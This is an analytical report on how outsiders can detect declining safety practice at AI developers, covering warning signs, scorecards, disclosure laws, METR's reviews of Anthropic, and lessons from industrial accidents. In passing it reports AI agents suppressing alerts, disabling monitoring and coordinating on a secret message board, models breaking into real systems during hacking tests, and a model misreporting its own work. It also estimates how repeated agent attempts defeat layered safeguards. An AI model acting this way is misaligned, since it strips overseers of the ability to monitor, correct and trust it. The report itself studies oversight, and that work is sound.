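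| Safety leaders leave after short periods | News reports, LinkedIn | Rapid turnover of plant managers at Texas City | Promotion, or a better offer from a rival |
| A post with safety duties stays empty | Posts named in the safety framework, company announcements | Gaps in a British nuclear site's staffing baseline | A careful search for a rare specialist |
| The system card comes out after the model | Dates of the two publications | Overdue inspections of safety-critical equipment | Testing finished on time but the write-up did not |
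| Outside testers get less time | System cards, testers' own accounts | Faults left unrepaired at Texas City to meet a restart date | Testers started earlier or had faster tools |
| Framework changes loosen the rules | Saved copies of earlier versions | Repeatedly postponed maintenance on Norwegian platforms | The old rule was badly designed |
| Staff leave and give safety as the reason | Resignation letters, posts, interviews | Concerns that nuclear workers report to the regulator | A personal dispute, or a disagreement over strategy |
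| Similar incidents recur | Company disclosures, court filings | Rising numbers of leaks at Texas City | The company began to look harder |
| The company stops answering safety surveys | Published survey responses | Texas City stopped counting completed safety tasks toward bonuses | Legal advice, or too many surveys |

Publication dates and framework wording are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare them. Staff numbers are harder, because some people never update their LinkedIn profiles and a title such as "research engineer" doesn't show whether someone tests models for danger. An outsider who counts the same way every six months can still learn something from the trend, even if the total is wrong.

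A developer may also have more than one framework, as OpenAI does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Someone who follows only the older framework could miss a change in the compliance framework, which carries legal penalties.

The number of people who resign and criticize their employer depends partly on their contracts. In its framework, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. If several people resigned from Anthropic and criticized it while Meta's former staff stayed silent, that would therefore be poor evidence that Meta takes safety more seriously.

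Incidents are hard to count too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, in September. Staff had missed it when they scanned about 141,000 transcripts, and found it while collecting records to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

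The count rose from three to four because Anthropic looked harder, so the rise is not a sign of decline. The four cases are also closer to a single failure, because all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

### What one reorganization is worth as evidence

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that safety is declining at a developer, and the developer then reorganizes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 80 percent of companies with declining safety reorganize in a given year, but so do 50 percent of healthy ones.

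Among 1,000 such developers, safety would be declining at 200, and 160 of those would reorganize. The other 800 would be healthy, and 400 of those would reorganize. Safety would therefore be declining at 160 of the 560 developers that reorganize. News of a reorganization should raise the outsider's estimate of the chance of a decline from 20 percent to about 29 percent, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation.

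A second sign helps more if it is rare at healthy companies. Suppose it appears at 40 percent of declining companies and 10 percent of healthy ones, whether or not they reorganize.

| Companies | Declining | Healthy | Share that are declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Reorganized | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| Reorganized and showed the second sign | 64 | 40 | 62% |

The general rule works with odds, meaning the chance that safety is declining divided by the chance that it is not:

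new odds = old odds × (how often declining companies show the sign ÷ how often healthy ones do)

The outsider starts with odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The reorganization multiplies these odds by 1.6 and the second sign multiplies them by 4, which brings them to 1.6. That is a probability of 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 62 percent.

The second sign is stronger, even though only 40 percent of declining companies show it. A reorganization is twice as common among declining companies, but too many healthy companies reorganize for it to separate the two groups. On the same numbers, a year without a reorganization would lower the estimated chance of decline by more than a reorganization would raise it. Only 40 declining companies and 400 healthy ones do not reorganize, so the chance would fall from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

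### Why signs arrive together

The 62 percent figure is correct only if healthy companies that reorganize are no more likely than other healthy companies to show the second sign, and the same is true among declining companies. Real signs are rarely independent in this way.

Suppose the second sign is the departure of the head of safety. As before, 80 of the 200 declining companies and 80 of the 800 healthy ones lose that person. But this time every departure happens at a company that has reorganized, because the new structure gave the job to someone else. Half of the 160 companies with both signs are healthy, so the suspicion reaches 50 percent instead of 62. If a reorganization always led to the head of safety's departure, the departure would add no information and the suspicion would stay at 29 percent.

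Someone using a checklist of warning signs can easily count one event several times. After OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026, they could have checked off a reorganization, a lost leader and a post with only an interim holder, though all three came from the same change of management.

Fast growth can also produce several signs of safety decline at a healthy company. It lowers median tenure, makes the old structure unworkable, and creates jobs faster than the company can fill them.

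Pressure to deliver can also produce several warning signs together at a company where safety really is declining. A rushed launch might leave outside testers with less time, delay the system card and lead a tester to resign. Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms now operate at once at AI developers: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. If they are right, declining companies will tend to show many signs together. This would help outsiders identify them only if healthy companies that are also growing fast showed that pattern less often.

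Press attention also affects which departures the public hears about. After the Hugging Face attack, journalists had more reason to ask about departures from OpenAI, and former employees had a larger audience, so a resignation that would have gone unreported in 2025 could make national news in late 2026.

Two signs are therefore most useful together when no single decision could have produced both. Suppose a developer loosens its framework in February, after a public debate about competitors, and an incident in October shows that staff have not fixed a fault they found a year earlier. The two events involve different people, and an outsider would learn of them from different sources. Growth might still have contributed to both, so the pair deserves less weight than the multiplication rule gives it.

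### Scorecards and proposed measures

Several groups have tried to collect such evidence systematically, and the broadest regular effort is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including company structure, whistleblower protection and external testing. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

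The institute publishes the index about twice a year and keeps most indicators the same, but a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a developer's safety has declined. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the previous edition and this one, which is almost no evidence that it got worse. Its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer.

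xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to dismiss. The company did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Some of the lower grade may reflect missing answers instead of weaker safety work, although a company that stops answering gives outsiders less reason for confidence.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also acknowledges that the index may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on visible practices. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The evidence for this edition ended on June 3, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's later merger of safety and research or the attack on Hugging Face.

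Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent.

Risk culture was one of the weakest areas. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on whether their frameworks make attention to risk part of employees' work. The chipmaker Nvidia scored 75 percent because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers discuss early warning signs. Anthropic scored 50 percent for requiring regular information security training for staff. xAI also scored 50 percent, for stating that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

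xAI did even better on encouraging staff to speak up, with 75 percent. But a few months after the company published that framework, a former employee called safety a "dead org" there. The score and the employee's remark don't contradict each other, because Stelling and colleagues measured what companies had promised in writing. They warn that a company may not keep its promises, or may have good practices that its framework leaves out. There is one further reason for caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which finished third.

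The scores are more useful for following one company over time, because the method stays fixed and the researchers published their reason for each score. They found, for example, that xAI had replaced several firm promises in its framework with "may" statements between February and August 2025, and that none of the 12 companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Neither scorecard includes staff numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies record how many researchers they employ, by team and seniority, as one of 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research. The count would exclude sales, legal and product staff. HR departments already have most of the data, and outsiders can estimate part of it from LinkedIn.

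A change in a safety team's size can be hard to interpret. The team may shrink because funding ran short, because the company changed strategy, or because agents now do some of the work. It may also grow just before agents take over completely, since the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures. If a safety team halves in size but the number of faults found after review stays flat, the team may have automated work successfully. If the faults double, the team is probably too small. No developer publishes both figures regularly, and Chan and colleagues expect some companies to share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments.

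### What the law makes visible

Laws can require companies to disclose information they would not volunteer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the rules in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the newest state law.

| Source of the duty | What a developer has to provide | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework; the state receives the incident reports |
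| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; the state receives the incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | An annual independent audit, starting in 2028 | Depends on how much of each audit becomes public |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A framework that meets set criteria | The EU's AI Office |
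| US share registration | Staff totals, revenue, large commitments and voting control | The public |

California's SB 53 makes two of the signs in the first table easier to interpret. Large developers that substantially change their frameworks have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. All large developers also have to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they release the model, so a late report may now violate state law as well as suggest haste.

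The same law could make framework changes harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers might respond by replacing "will" with "may", so outsiders would see looser rules even if the safety team worked exactly as before. The new wording would still matter, because a later executive could cut the safety work without breaking a promise.

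The EU code comes closest to addressing organizational decline. Companies that sign it commit to defining who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the organization. They also have to give those people enough staff, money, information and compute. A regulator who compared a company's descriptions from two consecutive years could see whether a duty was no longer assigned to anyone. But companies send the full documents to the AI Office, so the public has to rely on the regulator to notice and act.

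Anyone can read share filings, and companies risk lawsuits if they mislead investors in them. The best public figures on Anthropic's growth come from these filings. But they are designed to inform investors about the business. A listed US company must report the departure of its chief executive or finance chief within four business days. The rule does not normally cover a head of safety who is not a top executive. If OpenAI had been listed, it could probably have changed its head of preparedness three times without filing anything.

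The Illinois audits could fill some of these gaps if auditors look at staffing and decisions as well as documents. An audit that checks only compliance could miss the kind of drift Vaughan found at NASA.

### What inside access added at Anthropic

Some lapses produce no outside sign. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in one part of its operations. Contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models in that time, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders could not have worked this out from job changes or publication dates, and learned of it only because the company chose to tell them. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapse and for lowering its February verdict.

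METR then reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning model behavior that the developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws on the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

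The withheld examples also led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest case so far of inside access changing an outsider's view of a safeguard. Someone who read only the public report could have agreed that the risk was low, but for the wrong reason. The reason matters because if limited ability keeps the risk low, the next, more capable model could raise it even if the company weakens no safeguards.

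Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. It can't show whether the monitoring was weak because of too few staff, too little compute or an unsolved technical problem, which anyone investigating the organization would need to know. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor edits after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions.

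METR soon had much better access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on October 15 Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that the risk was low, but concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had changed that threshold since its previous risk report, so the two reports are harder to compare.

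The better access came with limits on what readers could see. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgment of that evidence. Anthropic's reason is sensible for research methods but would be much weaker for organizational facts, since knowing how long a safety post had been empty would teach a rival little about building a model.

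Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify a financial auditor. The essay came out a month before the new access began, but its point about authority still applies, because METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. The October review, in which METR judged a central part of Anthropic's report inadequate, is some evidence against the criticism that METR is too close to the company.

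METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses several developers together, covering the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part, so they can be compared using inside information. But the assessment covered only the four weeks to March 16, and OpenAI's staff first saw agents using a secret message board in late May. A good result in March would therefore have been weak evidence about safety in July.

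### From invited reviews to audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, tries to keep audit conclusions from going out of date. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them stopped being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, continuously monitor fast-changing software, and return after a major release or a serious incident.

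The proposal also sets out four levels of how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more unpublished information and assess the company as a whole. The researchers want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI.

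A developer's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit, while the public would still see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This partly answers Gyges's objection, because an auditor that was too lenient with a client could lose its accreditation.

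Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who have access without needing the developer's cooperation, get their funding elsewhere, and can publish what they find. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of airlines and the aviation regulator. They also propose an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for employees, like the one pilots use. Such reports could reveal problems long before anyone resigned over them.

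Neither proposal specifically lists a reorganization as a reason to call the auditors back, but adding it would fit Brundage and colleagues' scheme well. Auditors could state that their conclusions hold only while certain people have certain duties, such as responding to alerts at night or approving the restart of a test. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 would then have prompted a new review, as would Google's plan to move responsibility staff out of Google DeepMind.

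## Which lessons from industrial accidents fail to transfer to AI development?

Proposals to audit AI developers the way regulators inspect airlines or nuclear plants assume that all these organizations fail in similar ways. That assumption is well supported for failures involving people, deadlines and reporting lines. But other lessons from industrial accidents depend on conditions that AI developers lack, such as parts whose wear engineers can measure or a design that stays the same for years.

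### The case for borrowing

David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team around the start of October 2026, argued in an essay for The Atlantic for borrowing lessons from industrial accidents. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

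OpenAI often releases a system and then strengthens its safeguards when problems appear, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow larger as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

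Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. He wanted the debate to go beyond particular rules and laws to the culture at OpenAI and similar companies. His view resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, in which competent people followed the rules and still drifted toward disaster.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, The Express Tribune reported. It did so with Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before customers had used either model, which is more careful than trial and error. But it paused other training only after incidents involving its agents, the pattern Robinson criticized.

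Nuclear plants are an imperfect model because their safety practices have drifted too. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania spent years handling small faults with informal, unreported workarounds. When a valve stuck open in 1979, the operators misread the reactor's condition, and part of the core melted.

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms of drift in AI development. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure, so people who urge caution have to out-argue people who urge speed. Each release that passes without catastrophe makes it easier to accept the next, more capable model. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a launch. Outside oversight is weak, partly because people learn to evaluate the newest models by building them. Barkett and colleagues write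 that these mechanisms appeared separately in older disasters but all operate together at AI developers. That contrast seems overstated, since Vaughan found production pressure, reassuring precedents and structural secrecy together at NASA.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" as many people believe. They list six lessons from past disasters that technology companies have not learned: organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

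Robinson worries about machines that may become smarter than people, while Kroll and colleagues reject that focus and study how people, companies and software interact. Their agreement on organizational lessons, despite nearly opposite premises, is some evidence that those lessons don't depend on how powerful AI becomes. It offers less support for lessons about the machine itself.

### Measuring a model

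Engineers could take a shuttle's booster rockets apart after a flight and measure the damage to the seals. AI developers have no comparable way to measure whether a model is becoming more deceptive. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are more diffuse, and that it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a fault or normal. They argue that this increases the danger because people can't correct problems they can't see. That is a reason for more concern, but it also makes drift harder to trace. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's drift from its numerical limits, whereas an AI developer could become more tolerant of deception without changing any number.

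Older machines have also behaved in ways that baffled their engineers. Kroll and colleagues mention a shuttle mission on which a crack made one electronic part act like another, so that the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. However, a cracked part does not react to inspection, whereas some of OpenAI's agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A log without alerts could therefore mean either that nothing happened or that an agent hid what happened.

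The safeguards around a model are much easier to measure than the model itself. Before July 2026, anyone with access to OpenAI's records could have counted how many hacking evaluations were running without a monitor.

### A record that keeps restarting

A long accident-free record is evidence of safety only if the system stays roughly the same. If accidents happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−rT). That chance falls below 5 percent when *r* exceeds about 3/*T*, so an accident-free record makes any higher rate unlikely.

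The US Navy's 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident suggest a rate below about one in 1,800 reactor-years. For a new AI model, three months without an accident suggest only a rate below 12 accidents a year, and the model may be replaced before the evidence gets much better.

Heavy use can provide more evidence about some harms. If a model has a million conversations a day for 90 days and causes no serious harm, the rate of serious harm is probably below one in 30 million conversations, assuming someone would have noticed it. But ordinary conversations provide little evidence about whether a thousand agents will escape from a test.

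A company's on-call staff, approval process and alert rules may outlast any one model, though, so the company can learn over several models whether they work. NASA also had a short record, with 113 shuttle flights up to the loss of Columbia, and took too much comfort from it. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier launches as precedent rather than proof, and requiring fresh safety evidence for each new generation of models. A new model can behave worse than its predecessor within weeks, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

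### Short of attention more than money

BP and NASA's shuttle program weakened safety while cutting costs, but AI developers are spending several times more each year. A shrinking safety budget was a visible warning at both BP and NASA, but it may never appear at a company growing this fast. Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that human attention was the bottleneck.

But older industries also got into trouble by hurrying, as in two cases where saving money was not the main motive. Kroll and colleagues note that the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner. The submarine later sank, but nobody has established why. At Chernobyl, the plant postponed a safety test late into the night so that it could keep supplying power to factories that had quarterly quotas to meet. The delay created a dangerous condition that the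 late shift did not recognize.

Even a rich company may not be able to solve this problem by spending more. Software managers learned decades ago that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because more people have to coordinate. Likewise, if an AI developer doubles its safety team, its experienced testers may spend much of their time training the new staff. The lesson about pressure still holds, but the size of a safety budget is a poor measure of that pressure.

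### Agents as workers and as intruders

Accident investigators mostly study people, who get tired and worry about their careers. AI agents now do much of the work at AI developers, and rules that limit shift length or ban retaliation don't apply to them. Refineries can't review everything their operators did, but agents leave records complete enough that Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents it had missed.

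People who supervise AI agents face an old problem with automation. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1983 warning that people make poor backups for automated systems because they lose track of a system they aren't actively controlling. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had failed too. An employee who approves the work of 30 agents could similarly be formally responsible for actions they had no realistic chance to check.

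Agents create a further difficulty for Robinson's proposal of redundancy. An agent can search for the holes in Reason's layers of defence. Suppose a test environment has three barriers, each of which fails once in ten attempts, independently of the others. A single attempt to escape has only a one in 1,000 chance of success. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is:

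1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did on their message boards, could do better still.

Redundancy also works badly if the layers share a weakness. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of misbehavior will together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same cases, as they could if both run on the same model. Computer security may be a better guide than nuclear engineering, because security staff expect an opponent to keep probing their defences.

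### Safety that sells

Unlike a refinery's flare, which only burns off waste gas, a model that follows instructions and reports honestly on its own work is something a developer can sell. Commercial pressure can therefore lead AI developers to fund some safety research. When GPT-6.1 Astra was less truthful about what it had done, OpenAI had both business and safety reasons to worry.

This advantage is real but not new. American nuclear sites with better safety culture scores tended to lose less production the following year. BP failed to prevent the 2004 pipe fire at Texas City despite having strong financial reasons to do so.

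Kroll and colleagues argue that many AI safety methods are based on a confusion between safety and better functioning. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product, but it may also follow a criminal's instructions more reliably. Few customers will pay extra for tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, or for monitoring that uses a lot of computing power. This testing and monitoring competes with the product for resources, much as maintenance did at BP. If a developer counts all its reliability research as safety work, its total safety work could grow while less profitable work of this kind shrinks.

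### Talking openly about the danger

Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of the risks than staff at NASA, Boeing or the US nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. Developers employ safety researchers and publish warnings about their own technology, and talking about safety is part of some companies' brand.

Engineers openly opposed launching Challenger the night before it broke apart, and managers overruled them. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. They cite experiments in which people appointed to play devil's advocate had little effect when the group saw their dissent as a formality. Unless an organization decides in advance that certain objections will be decisive, critics must win the same argument every time.

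Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that awareness can't prevent drift unless the structure behind it changes, but they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. Open discussion still has a practical benefit. The public knows far more about safety disputes at OpenAI than it knew about the shuttle's seals before 1986.

### The reorganizations nobody investigated

The accident record would have a serious flaw even if AI developers were exactly like refineries. Investigators study organizations that had disasters, so readers can't learn from their reports how many others reorganized and remained safe.

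If ten of 1,000 companies doing hazardous work have a disaster over a decade, investigators might find that nine of the ten had reorganized beforehand. Whether this suggests that reorganizing raises the risk of disaster depends on how many of the 1,000 companies reorganized.

| | If 600 companies reorganized | If 900 companies reorganized |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters among companies that reorganized | 9 of 600 (1.5%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
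| Disasters among the rest | 1 of 400 (0.25%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Risk after reorganizing, compared with the rest | Six times as high | The same |

The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases. Large companies reorganize often, so the second case is not far-fetched.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases don't show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined. But the review covered research that applied this idea, so it was likely to find examples, and the drift in those examples did not necessarily lead to disaster.

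Accident reports can still show how harm happens, as the Texas City documents do, because that evidence doesn't depend on what other companies did. The Baker Panel's findings at BP's other US refineries also provide some of the comparison that accident reports usually lack.

Some researchers study organizations that stay safe despite unreliable equipment. Kroll and colleagues report that these organizations tend to value maintenance, investigate small irregularities and make clear who is accountable for decisions. A study of successes alone would have the opposite bias from a study of accidents alone, because organizations that failed may have done the same things.

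A better study would start with reorganizations and track what follows. British nuclear operators keep registers of organizational changes, including those that end well. Researchers could compare changes that had a proper advance review with those that did not, counting small failures because disasters are too rare to compare. AI developers would need similar registers, because journalists are more likely to report a safety team's breakup than its continued work.

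### Learning or drift?

A company that changes its safety rules may be learning from experience or drifting toward danger. Barkett and colleagues admit that the current evidence, including staff departures and revised frameworks, fits both explanations. They propose a way to tell the two apart but have not carried it out.

Researchers would collect every published version of the developers' frameworks and record whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser. They would then place the revisions on a timeline with safety findings (such as incidents) and competitors' moves (such as launches). If a company is learning, its rules should change after new safety findings, and its danger thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If it is drifting, its rules should loosen after competitors' moves, and exceptions for competition should become entrenched.

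A few known changes show how this might work:

| Change | Direction | Apparent trigger | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust its rules after a rival's risky release (April 2025) | Looser | Competition | Drift |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause regardless of competitors (February 2026) | Looser | Competition | Drift |
| OpenAI requires monitors when it tests powerful models with tools (August 2026) | Stricter | The Hugging Face attack | Learning |
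| Google DeepMind extends its framework to manipulation | Broader | Unclear | Unclear |

Four selected examples can't settle the question, and a full study would have to deal with several problems.

Whether a change loosens or tightens a safeguard matters as much as what triggered it. NASA's engineers accepted more seal damage after inspecting and analyzing it, so each loosening of the standard followed new safety information. A researcher who recorded only the trigger would classify Vaughan's main example of drift as learning. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which Kroll and colleagues also discuss, is similar. A stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off a run on the bank.

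A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was useless, so the loosening alone doesn't show that safety has weakened. Researchers would need to check whether the company gave evidence for the change and whether another safeguard replaced the old one.

Competitors also launch models so often that a revision will usually follow a launch by chance. If launches come at random, twice a month on average, about 86 percent of revisions made for unrelated reasons would still follow a launch within 30 days. Researchers would have to compare the revisions with randomly chosen dates, or use rarer events such as a rival overtaking the company.

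Published rules can differ from practice. OpenAI read one of its requirements more narrowly than outside experts did, and comparing framework texts would not have revealed this. Barkett and colleagues suggest placing former employees' accounts on the same timeline. That would help if the accounts were independent, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

### Sorting the lessons

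The lessons that transfer best concern people and decisions. Those that fail mostly assume a machine that changes slowly and breaks in known ways.

| Lesson from older industries | Does it transfer? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner for every safety duty before a reorganization | Yes | A duty can lose its owner whatever the company makes |
| Make people who want to proceed show that it is safe | Yes | OpenAI adopted this principle for severe alerts |
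| Decide in advance which objections will stop a launch | Yes | Awareness of a danger does not stop a launch by itself |
| Watch for cuts to safety budgets | With changes | Track experienced people's time, testing time and compute for each release |
| Build several layers of defence | With changes | Use different kinds of safeguard and expect agents to probe them |
| Keep a person as the last safeguard | With changes | Pause automatically and have a person approve the restart |
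| Track small failures over time | With changes | Count failures of monitors and responses to alerts as well as bad behavior by models |
| Trust a design after years without an accident | No | A new model may replace the old one within months |
| Calculate the overall risk from the failure rates of parts | No | A new model has no established rates, and its failures may not be independent |
| Write the rules after investigating accidents | Not for the worst failures | There may be no chance to recover |

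Calculating a system's risk from its parts has misled older industries too. Kroll and colleagues point out that multiplying small probabilities can give engineers a false sense of control.

The most disputed question is whether AI developers can rely on learning from accidents after they happen. Investigators of past disasters could usually work out what had happened and recommend reforms. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or to understand. Kroll and colleagues set such scenarios aside, and learning afterward is more realistic for many of the failures they study. In one case, a model for allocating healthcare used past spending to measure how ill patients were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Researchers could find that flaw in the data, and developers could choose a better measure.

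Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. Developers would need positive evidence of safety before each step, and someone independent of the people who want to ship could halt the process. This would let developers learn from use while limiting the damage from each mistake. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so the first stage would have to begin before any release.
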